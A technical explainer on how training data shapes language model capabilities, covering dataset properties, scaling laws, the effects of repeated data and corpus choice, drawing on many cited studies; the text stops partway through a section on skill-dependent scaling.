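# How training data determines what AI models can do

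## What it means for training data to determine what a model can do

An AI model learns from its training data, which are mostly text and computer code for language models and protein or genome sequences for specialised biology models. Training begins with a model whose internal settings are random, so almost every word, fact and procedure the finished model can use came from the data in some way. Developers choose datasets to give models particular abilities, and some researchers propose leaving material out to prevent dangerous ones. Both groups assume that data determine what a model can do. But "determine" can mean several things, and some of the resulting claims are false.

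### Basic terms

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, each often a word or part of one. Inside, it is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, its parameters; an "8B" model has eight billion of them. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model receives a passage from a large corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text that the developers held back from training. For a held-out text of $n$ tokens it is

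$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A model that gave probability one half to every correct token would have a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Post-training comes after pretraining and uses demonstrations of good answers, preferences between answers, or tasks with a reward.

Users care about a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone prompts and equips it properly, and loss measures this only indirectly. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam over many academic subjects. A poor prompt can make a benchmark score understate capability, and test items that leaked into the training data can make the score overstate it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points to an extreme case. When the test appears in the data for midtraining,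 a short stage of training on selected text after the main pretraining run, rewarding the model on spurious grounds can raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers.

Most of a pretraining corpus comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, lists the usual additions: code from GitHub, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the whole recipe. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters against spam, adult sites, malformed text and languages other than English removed 84.6 percent of them, and deduplication cut the remaining 39 billion or so to 9.7 billion. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent were web pages,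 13.6 percent academic PDFs and 6.9 percent code. Most of the rest came from mathematical web pages and research papers, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04 percent of the mix.

Other corpora have quite different mixes of content. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the older web corpus C4 contains no code or mathematics, whereas these make up 15 percent of the first-stage data for the model SmolLM3. Newer corpora also include synthetic text, which other models wrote or rewrote. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training run of about 20 trillion tokens. Its sources included synthetic web pages and a pool of 1.57 trillion tokens of mathematics, code and general exercises in the format of post-training demonstrations. The mix can also change during a run. In *A.X K2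 Technical Report* (2026), web text falls from about 70 percent of the first pretraining stage to about 10 percent of the last.

A model's training data includes its reinforcement learning tasks as well as its pretraining corpus. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a kind of post-training, the model attempts a problem, say in mathematics, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Although the model writes the text it learns from, the developer chooses the problems and the checker, which determine which attempts earn a reward. Ettinger and colleagues released their problems as datasets alongside the pretraining text. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) likewise describes this method as "vitally dependent" on its datasets.

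### Four properties of a dataset

Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, 1 percent of them medical. The medical text consists of reference articles, and forty of them state that one drug makes another more dangerous. The model's task is to answer pharmacists' questions.

The amount of data is the number of tokens. Composition is the set of sources and the share of each, which practitioners call the data mixture. Frequency is the number of times some particular fact or skill appears. Closeness is how far the training text resembles the task in subject, in form and in what it requires of the reader. Each of these can change while the other three stay put:

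| Version of the corpus | Tokens | Medical share | Documents stating the interaction | Form of the medical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 billion | 1% | 40 | Reference articles |
| Larger amount | 200 billion | 1% | 40 | Reference articles |
| Different composition | 100 billion | 5% | 40 | Reference articles |
| Higher frequency | 100 billion | 1% | 400 | Reference articles |
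| Closer to the task | 100 billion | 1% | 40 | Pharmacists' questions and answers |

Changing one property of the training data while holding the others fixed takes careful construction. Doubling the corpus leaves the count at forty mentions only if none of the new text discusses the two drugs. Even then, the number of mentions per billion tokens halves, so a theory of learning has to specify whether the count or the rate matters. Raising the medical share of the corpus to 5 percent without changing its size or the number of mentions means adding four billion tokens of medical text on other subjects and removing four billion tokens of nonmedical text. Closeness differs from the other properties because it relates a dataset to a task. If the pharmacists start writing in Finnish, closeness drops even though the corpus stays the same.

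"Amount" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the number of tokens the model processes or the number of unique tokens. The two differ when text is repeated. The developers of Olmo 3 had 137 billion tokens of code in their pool and put 409 billion into the mix, so each code token appears about three times on average. Repetition raises the frequency of every fact in the repeated text.

### Three claims in one verb

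The claim that training data determine a capability can mean that the data are necessary, so that no model acquires the capability without them. It can also mean that the data are sufficient, so that any model trained on them acquires the capability. Or it can mean only that changing the data, with everything else held fixed, changes the capability.

The forty documents in the invented corpus may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn the drug interaction. A model trained without them might still infer it from separate articles on how the liver breaks down each drug, and a very small model trained on them might fail to retain it. Even so, increasing the number of mentions from forty to four hundred could raise the share of correct answers.

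Whether training data is necessary for a capability depends heavily on what "data" means. *From Tokens To Agents* describes a model's knowledge as bounded by its training data. This is hard to dispute if "data" means the whole corpus and everything that follows from it, but often wrong if it means any one document. Removing material to make a model safer works only if that material is necessary for the dangerous capability. Inferring a model's dangers from a list of its datasets requires the data to be close to sufficient for the model's capabilities. A developer choosing between two corpora needs only the weaker claim that changing the data changes what the model can do.

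In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker (2023) makes the boldest claim that training data is sufficient to determine what a model does. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he concluded that, with enough parameters and training time, a model's behaviour depends on "your dataset, nothing else", and that the architecture and optimiser only serve to apply computing power to approximating the data.

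### The same data, models of different size

A model's size limits how much it can learn from its training data. A model with a thousand parameters cannot store the facts in a trillion tokens. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained Transformers, the standard design for language models, with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of the same filtered and partly rewritten web text. The models scored 44.5, 53.2 and 60.6 percent on MMLU, respectively. Doubling the smallest model's training to two trillion tokens raised its score only to 45.5 percent.

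So this corpus was not sufficient for an MMLU score of 60. Betker could reply that 1.3 billion parameters are too few, and his condition does cover this case. But his claim then depends heavily on that condition, and amounts to saying that data determine the outcome once model size no longer matters.

Architecture also affected what the models in Allen-Zhu's runs could do. Allen-Zhu trained Transformers and linear models on the same corpus. Linear models compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every token. Some of them matched or beat the Transformers on an average of thirteen standard benchmarks, but every linear model did worse than the Transformers of its size at the basic task of finding a birth year stated somewhere in 500 tokens of background text.

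Betker's view holds up better for predictions of single words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models of three architectures, with 130 to 169 million parameters, on the same text in the same order. From the eightieth training step on, the models' log-probabilities for words correlated at 0.93 or higher across architectures. Across a larger collection of models, word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98 percent of the variance in word log-probabilities. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu's result, because two models can assign similar probabilities to nearly every word of ordinary prose and still differ on the rare token that requires looking something up.

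Even the Transformers failed one task. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says which of them shares a birth year with each of three others. To give the birth year of someone in the second group, the model must first find the match in the first group and then recall that person's year. Guessing gets a third of the answers right, and no model reliably did better. The 8B Transformers reached about 50 percent when the prompt contained only these statements, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text were added around them. Allen-Zhu recommends putting reasoning examples into pretraining early, which implies that the models failed because they lacked the right data. That may well be correct, but all 64 runs used the same corpus, so they don't show whether the cause was the data or too few parameters.

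### The same model size, different data

Changing the training data changed what Nvidia's 8B models could do. Nvidia trained each model on a trillion tokens from a different corpus. According to Allen-Zhu, the model trained on Nemotron-CC, which is filtered and rewritten, scored 3 points higher on a common benchmark average than the one trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are also heavily filtered web text, but they aren't rewritten.

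Changing the training data can make a model better at one skill and worse at another, and an average score can hide this. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compared matched small models trained on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a mixture that includes child-directed speech, dialogue and simple encyclopedia text. The BabyLM models scored higher in all 20 matched comparisons on a test of grammar, while the Britannica models scored higher in 18 of 20 on a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes. Among 58-million-parameter models trained on ten million words with help from larger models' predictions, BabyLM models scored 71.8 on grammar against 64.7 for Britannica models, and Britannica models scored 37.1 on tracking against 14.8 for BabyLM models. The grammar gap held throughout, but the tracking gap was fragile.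 It shrank to three points without the larger models' help, and it reversed in a repeat run.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public corpora from the same years and measured how much each improvement reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. Better data reduced it by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Across all combinations, adding a data effect to a model effect accounted for 88 percent of the variance in scores.

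"Recipe" here means architecture, optimiser and the like. Parameter count was free to vary to suit each computing budget, so the result doesn't show that data matters more than model size. The runs were also tiny by industrial standards, and Patel and Han think that large models may gain less from careful selection of text. More generally, the share of an outcome due to data is defined only for a particular set of datasets and models. Adding a thousand-parameter model to the grid, for example, would make the model effect far larger than any other.

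### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence about the effect of changing data comes from controlled training runs, in which researchers train models from scratch and vary only the data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a large open collection of 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and 3 random seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation between billion-parameter runs that differed only in the seed reached 2 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence that one corpus is better than another.

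The main limit on controlled training experiments is cost, which *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) stresses in proposing to fit many experiments into one run. DataDecide took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, and its largest models had a billion parameters. One of Allen-Zhu's 8B runs cost roughly $100,000. Most controlled evidence therefore comes from models much smaller than the ones people use, and applying it to larger models assumes that the findings still hold.

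Choosing the training corpus also doesn't isolate the effect of any one of its properties. Vaira and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two corpora cannot show whether register, discourse structure, repetition or something else produced their result. The amount of data differed too, since BabyLM had 1.37 times as many tokens as Britannica for the same number of words, though most of the pattern remained when BabyLM's training steps were capped at Britannica's. Researchers who want to isolate one property often write the data themselves. *LECAT* (2026) reports that released models adapt poorly to context when they use what they have learned about categories. The mixed documents in those models' training data could confound that finding, so the project then trained a 68-million-parameter model on simple stories that included, at fixed intervals, facts about invented groups, such as that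 "valins" are poor.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) partly closes the gap in scale. Its controlled experiments show that data composition determines which phases a model goes through as it learns to compare entities, and the same phases appear in models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that data composition causes the phases in those models too.

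Estimates of influence made after training rank second. Training data attribution, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, estimates how a model's output would change if developers removed a training example or gave it a different weight. This is the right thing to estimate, and the methods work on large models that nobody will train twice. However, an exact answer would require retraining, so the methods approximate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of actually changing the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Influence estimates are good for finding examples worth testing, but they are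 weak support for a causal claim until someone has checked them against retrained models.

Correlation across released models is weak evidence of what training data does, because, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, such models differ in data, optimiser and design all at once. The data are often not public, even for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) tracks disclosure across releases and treats the size of the data and their composition by subject as separate items. A correlation study would need both. Llama 3, Meta's open-weight family, adapts unusually easily to long documents, but because its pretraining data were undisclosed, outsiders could not tell whether the data or the architecture was responsible. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found that architecture was a primary cause, which anyone who attributed the result to the data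 would have missed.

Released models are useful because they are often the only evidence about systems at the largest scale. A single released model can also disprove the claim that a capability requires certain training material, if the model has the capability and its fully published corpus lacks that material.

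## How much data a model has seen, and what repetition adds

Amount is the easiest of a dataset's four properties to vary in a controlled way, because a developer can train on a larger or smaller sample of the same corpus. Researchers have done this often enough to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from model size, data or computation. The best-known one is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

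where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model processes in training. Researchers find the five constants by training many models and fitting the formula to their final losses.

### The law term by term

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would often give the next token a low probability. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent the patterns in the text, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on too little text. More data does not reduce $A/N^{\alpha}$, so even with unlimited data, a small model would have a higher loss than a large one.

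The law came from work at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of each quantity when the other wasn't the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters multiplied loss by about 0.95, and doubling the data multiplied it by about 0.94. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

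The advice was wrong, largely because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training works best when the learning rate falls to a small value just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they are, so they underestimated how fast data should grow with computation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) matched the schedule to the length of each run, trained over 400 models, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then used the same amount of computation as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.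 Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues also introduced the three-term law and reported $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these values, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term 0.25, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's smaller data term more than makes up for its larger size term. Because the exponents are small, both terms shrink slowly with scale, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens.

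*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce the fit behind these constants and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published values. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected fit agrees with the two other methods in the original paper, so the advice on equal scaling still holds. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change a study's conclusions.

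Training a standard model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between size and data. The usual rule of thumb, from Chinchilla, is 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers often train small models on far more data because they cost less to run afterwards. Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on about 770 tokens per parameter. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, doubling its trillion tokens would lower loss by only about 0.03, while increasing its size to 8 billion parameters would lower it by about 0.15. The formula's constants come from a different corpus, but the pattern fits Allen-Zhu's MMLU scores, which rose far more with model size than with extra data.

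### Why power laws might arise

One explanation for the power law in data is that a few patterns in text are very common and most are rare. Suppose the $k$-th most common pattern appears with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$, with $s$ above zero, and suppose a model learns any pattern after a fixed number of appearances. Then $D$ tokens are enough to learn roughly the $D^{1/(1+s)}$ most common patterns. The patterns the model has not learned make up a share of the text proportional to $D^{-s/(1+s)}$, which is a power law. Each tenfold increase in data adds rarer patterns, which are therefore less useful on average. This account is simplified and does not derive the measured exponents, because real patterns overlap and differ in difficulty.

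A small drop in average loss can hide a large change in a particular ability, because a specialist fact may appear in so little of the text that learning it hardly lowers the average.

### Total tokens and unique tokens

The three-term law assumes that every token is new. If a corpus has $U$ unique tokens and training makes $R$ passes, or epochs, the model processes $D = RU$ tokens. Repeated tokens take as much computation as new ones but improve the model less. Even Chinchilla's training repeated some data. It made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but used only about an eighth of the available GitHub code.

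In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025, first circulated in 2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much language models gain from repeated training data. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the web corpus C4, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. With the same amount of computing, training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on fresh data and made no difference on downstream tasks. By around 40 epochs, further repetition did not help.

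They described this by replacing $D$ in the law with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right).$$

The constant $R^{*}$ controls how quickly repeated tokens lose value, and its fitted value for ordinary language models is about 15. At that value, a billion unique tokens repeated for four epochs count as 3.7 billion fresh ones. Sixteen epochs count as 10.5 billion and forty as 14.9 billion. The total never exceeds $U(1+R^{*})$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, so the limit here is 16 billion. A similar formula discounts parameters when the model is too large for its unique data.

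### When repetition makes a model worse

Under the effective-data formula, repetition can stop helping but can never do harm. In practice, a model can overfit, meaning it learns details of the training passages at the expense of predicting new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in several models trained on 100 million unique tokens, where loss rose at 200 epochs before falling again. They left out most such runs when fitting the formula.

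Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token in full and add a separate charge for overfitting. The simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The penalty for repeating data grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token. With only one epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the original law. The penalty's size also depends on one new constant, $P$. More flexible versions fit better, and in them each additional epoch increases the penalty by more than the one before.

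A formula that fits past training runs can still lead to poor choices for new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues tested theirs by training new models. For 250 million unique tokens and $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, they used each of three laws to calculate the best model size and number of epochs, then trained a model with those settings. The original Chinchilla law led to 280 million parameters and 12 epochs, with a perplexity of 25.3 (perplexity is the exponential of loss, so lower is better). Muennighoff and colleagues' law led to 500 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a perplexity of 23.9. Lovelace and colleagues' law led to 700 million parameters and 5 epochs, with a perplexity of 22.9. It also gave the best results in the other two settings they tried, and on an average of 19 downstream tasks.

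This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to increase epochs slightly faster than parameters as computation grows. Lovelace and colleagues trace the conflict to the constants in the older study's base law, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. With those constants, the law explained only 71 percent of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, which repeated no data. Refitting the constants raised this to 99 percent, and with the new constants the two analyses agree. This is good evidence that the old advice resulted partly from poorly fitted constants, although Lovelace and colleagues' main set of runs stopped at a billion parameters and 16 epochs.

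### What a repeated token is worth

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the effect of repetition more directly. They trained a grid of models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text from Common Crawl, for 1 to 16 epochs and with 5 to 300 total tokens per parameter. Single-epoch runs at every size let them compare each repeated run with one epoch on the same text and with training on an equal number of fresh tokens.

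Comparing with one epoch on the same text gives the value of repetition. If $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the amount of fresh data that would have produced the same loss, the average value of a repeated token is

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}.$$

A value of 1 means a repeated token is worth as much as a new one. A second epoch had a value between 0.87 and 1.02 at every budget. The value fell with further epochs, and fastest in models trained on fewer tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, it dropped from about 0.9 at two epochs to zero or below at eight, compared with a drop to only about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter.

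Comparing with fresh text gives the cost. Chai and Xiong report loss in bits per byte, which uses base-2 logarithms and divides by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. The excess loss followed

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\frac{N}{U},$$

where $z$ is the same combination that appears in Lovelace and colleagues' charge for overfitting. The formula explained 96 percent of the variance. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, at about $2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$ epochs.

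This example uses a model with 200 million parameters and a corpus of 1 billion unique tokens. Chai and Xiong count parameters slightly differently across formulas, because only some include the table that turns tokens into numbers, but the example uses a single count.

| Epochs | Tokens per parameter | $z$ | Excess loss over fresh data (bits per byte) | Epochs at which repeats fall to half value |
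|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 80 | 3.0 | 0.066 | 7.7 |

This model's run reaches the half-value point at about six epochs. At four epochs, its repeated tokens are still worth more than half as much as fresh ones, but by sixteen the run is well past that point. The half-value point moves during the run because it depends on total training per parameter, which rises with every epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives repeated tokens a higher value, averaging 0.63 of a fresh token in a sixteen-epoch run.

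The excess loss is measured against training on 16 billion fresh tokens. A developer with only 1 billion doesn't have that option and has to decide how many times to repeat them. In separate runs on 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found that loss was lowest at roughly $4.5\,(U/N)^{0.51}$ epochs, or about ten for a model of this size. More epochs can therefore still lower the loss after the average repeated token has lost half its value, but sixteen epochs is too many.

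Their grid also supports a separate penalty for overfitting. Among repeated runs that could be compared with a single epoch on the same amount of unique text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss, which the effective-data formula rules out. Adding a penalty in $z$ to the Chinchilla law reduced the typical prediction error from 13 percent to 3 percent. These results cover only loss in small models trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting. Chai and Xiong did not test downstream abilities.

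### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Some studies report that larger models suffer more from repetition, and others find little effect of size or the opposite. Chai and Xiong show that the answer depends on what the experimenter holds fixed as the models grow. They ran three versions of the experiment on the same kind of web text:

| Held fixed as models grow | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | The best number of epochs fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
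| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | The best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| 20 total tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset repeated eight times | The cost fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion |

The variable $z$ explains the direction of all three results. With a fixed corpus, a model ten times larger has ten times as many parameters per unique token, so $z$ rises tenfold. If the corpus grows with the model, $z$ stays almost the same. It falls slightly in larger models because the table that turns tokens into numbers takes up a smaller share of their parameters. This drop roughly matches the smaller penalty in the last row. A large model therefore needs fewer epochs only if it gets no more unique data than a small one.

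Two studies differ more narrowly on how to use more computation on a fixed corpus, but their findings are compatible because they cover different ratios of tokens to parameters. In Chai and Xiong's fit, model size and epochs grow together until loss stops improving. With 500 million unique tokens, that happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues find further gains from larger models trained for fewer epochs. Those models would have fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, which is outside Chai and Xiong's grid.

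### The pattern of repetition

Two training runs with the same token count can end with different losses. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each block of text several times in a row raised loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats across epochs. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed loss by less than 0.01. The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on GitHub code had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest value, while one trained on books showed no rise. Code is more predictable token by token, and across seven sources, heavy repetition did more harm when the text was more predictable.

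Most corpora repeat only some of their documents, often by accident. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* by filling 10 percent of the training budget with repeated documents and varying the number of distinct documents. A medium-sized pool did more damage than either a large pool repeated a few times, which is nearly fresh data, or a tiny pool repeated thousands of times. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times.

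At that point, the model did no better than one trained without repetition using about two-thirds of the computation. Across all runs, repetition raised loss by only 1 to 4 percent in the worst cases, but loss falls so slowly with added computation that even a small rise cancels the benefit of a lot of computation. The exact fraction, about two-thirds, is uncertain because Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted their reference curve to six runs. The peak is better established, since it appeared at all six model sizes.

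### Stretching a fixed corpus

When computation is plentiful and text is scarce, developers can change the training method so that the model learns more from each token. The simplest change is stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training and makes overfitting harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the standard setting reduced the overfitting constant $P$ by about 70 percent. Strong weight decay made single-epoch training worse, so it helps only when the data is repeated enough. With 250 million unique tokens and $10^{19}$ operations, the best configuration under standard weight decay had 3 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 23.1. Under strong weight decay, a model with 1 billion parameters reached 20.3.

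Diffusion language models at first seemed to offer a much larger gain. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model hides a random selection of tokens and predicts them from the text on both sides, so the same passage gives it a different prediction task in each epoch. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated $R^{*}$ at about 500 for these models, compared with 15 for ordinary ones. On 100 million unique tokens, diffusion models reached their best loss at 500 epochs and ordinary models at 50.

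Much of that advantage came from weak regularisation (the general term for methods such as weight decay) in the ordinary models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million unique tokens. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the ordinary model may not have been better, but the large gap had gone. Random hiding still helped a little, since adding a training task on partly hidden text improved ordinary models as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

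Developers can also use ensembling, which means training several models on the same corpus and averaging their predictions. Chai and Xiong cite work by Kim and colleagues in which strong weight decay and ensembling let loss keep falling as models got larger while the corpus stayed the same size. When a corpus stops being useful therefore depends on the training method as well as the text. None of these methods can teach a model a fact that the corpus neither states nor implies, though repetition gives the model more chances to learn the facts that are there.

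### How much text is left

Scaling parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, as Chinchilla's scaling rule requires, takes a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues give one estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection by Villalobos and colleagues that developers may exhaust the world's public human-written text by 2028. Two 2026 papers, one by Chai and Xiong and one by Xu and colleagues, still rely on Villalobos and colleagues' 2024 work for the claim that the supply of text is falling behind demand.

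Such dates are uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier projection by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Chudnovsky and colleagues write that developers have already exhausted the high-quality public corpora, but they didn't measure this. The date depends heavily on which text counts as usable. Olmo 3's filters discarded most web documents, so a developer with looser standards would have a larger stock.

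Training can also keep growing after the stock of data is used up. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so going from one epoch to four allows sixteen times as much computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, four epochs give $z = 0.6$ for a model of any size, and Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that the repetition raises loss by about 0.012 bits per byte. No one has shown that the formula holds for models a thousand times larger than those in the grid.

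## How the choice and quality of sources change what a model learns

Two corpora of the same size can produce models with different abilities, even when the models predict ordinary text about equally well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues measured this in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) by comparing each model's loss on general text with its loss on test questions.

### Loss on one dataset against loss on another

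Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint has a loss on general text and a loss on test questions, so it makes one point on a graph. As training continues, both losses usually fall, and the points form a curve running down and to the left. Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted these curves with

$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}.$$

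$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on the general text and on the test. $K$ and $\kappa$ set how steep the curve is and how much it bends. If two training setups share a curve, models with equal loss on general text also have equal loss on the test.

The researchers then changed one factor at a time, retrained models from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, from their own models of about 420 million parameters and from released models. Changing the corpus moved the curve most. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, had a minor effect. So did replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, whose memory has a fixed size. Model size, optimiser settings and the length of text the model reads at once had almost no effect.

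The table gives losses for the paper's own models after about 8 billion tokens of training. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA tests physical common sense. The Pile is a mixture of web text and other sources, and the version used here excludes its copyrighted parts.

| Corpus | Model | General text, average | Five tests, average | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
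|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their average test losses differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from MMLU. The C4 models do better on HellaSwag and PIQA, so neither corpus is better on every test. The MMLU losses are also noisy. A slightly smaller Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.26 instead of 2.14, although it still beat the models of its size trained on the other two corpora.

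Size and architecture still matter. A larger model follows the same curve but gets further along it, so it ends with a lower loss on both datasets. The tests also left out some skills that depend on architecture, such as the birth-year lookup in Allen-Zhu's experiments, and the main experiments used only three corpora and small models.

A more serious limit is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured only the loss on the correct answer, not accuracy, which also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. Their Mamba model never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, yet its losses there followed the formula as well as they did on any other test. Their results are good evidence that data determine how loss on general text relates to loss on a task, but extending that conclusion to capability needs separate evidence.

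### Knowledge needs parameters and code needs data

The best balance between model size and data also depends on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine computing budgets. At each budget, a larger model had to train on fewer tokens. They then found the model size with the lowest loss on factual questions and the size with the lowest loss on programming tasks.

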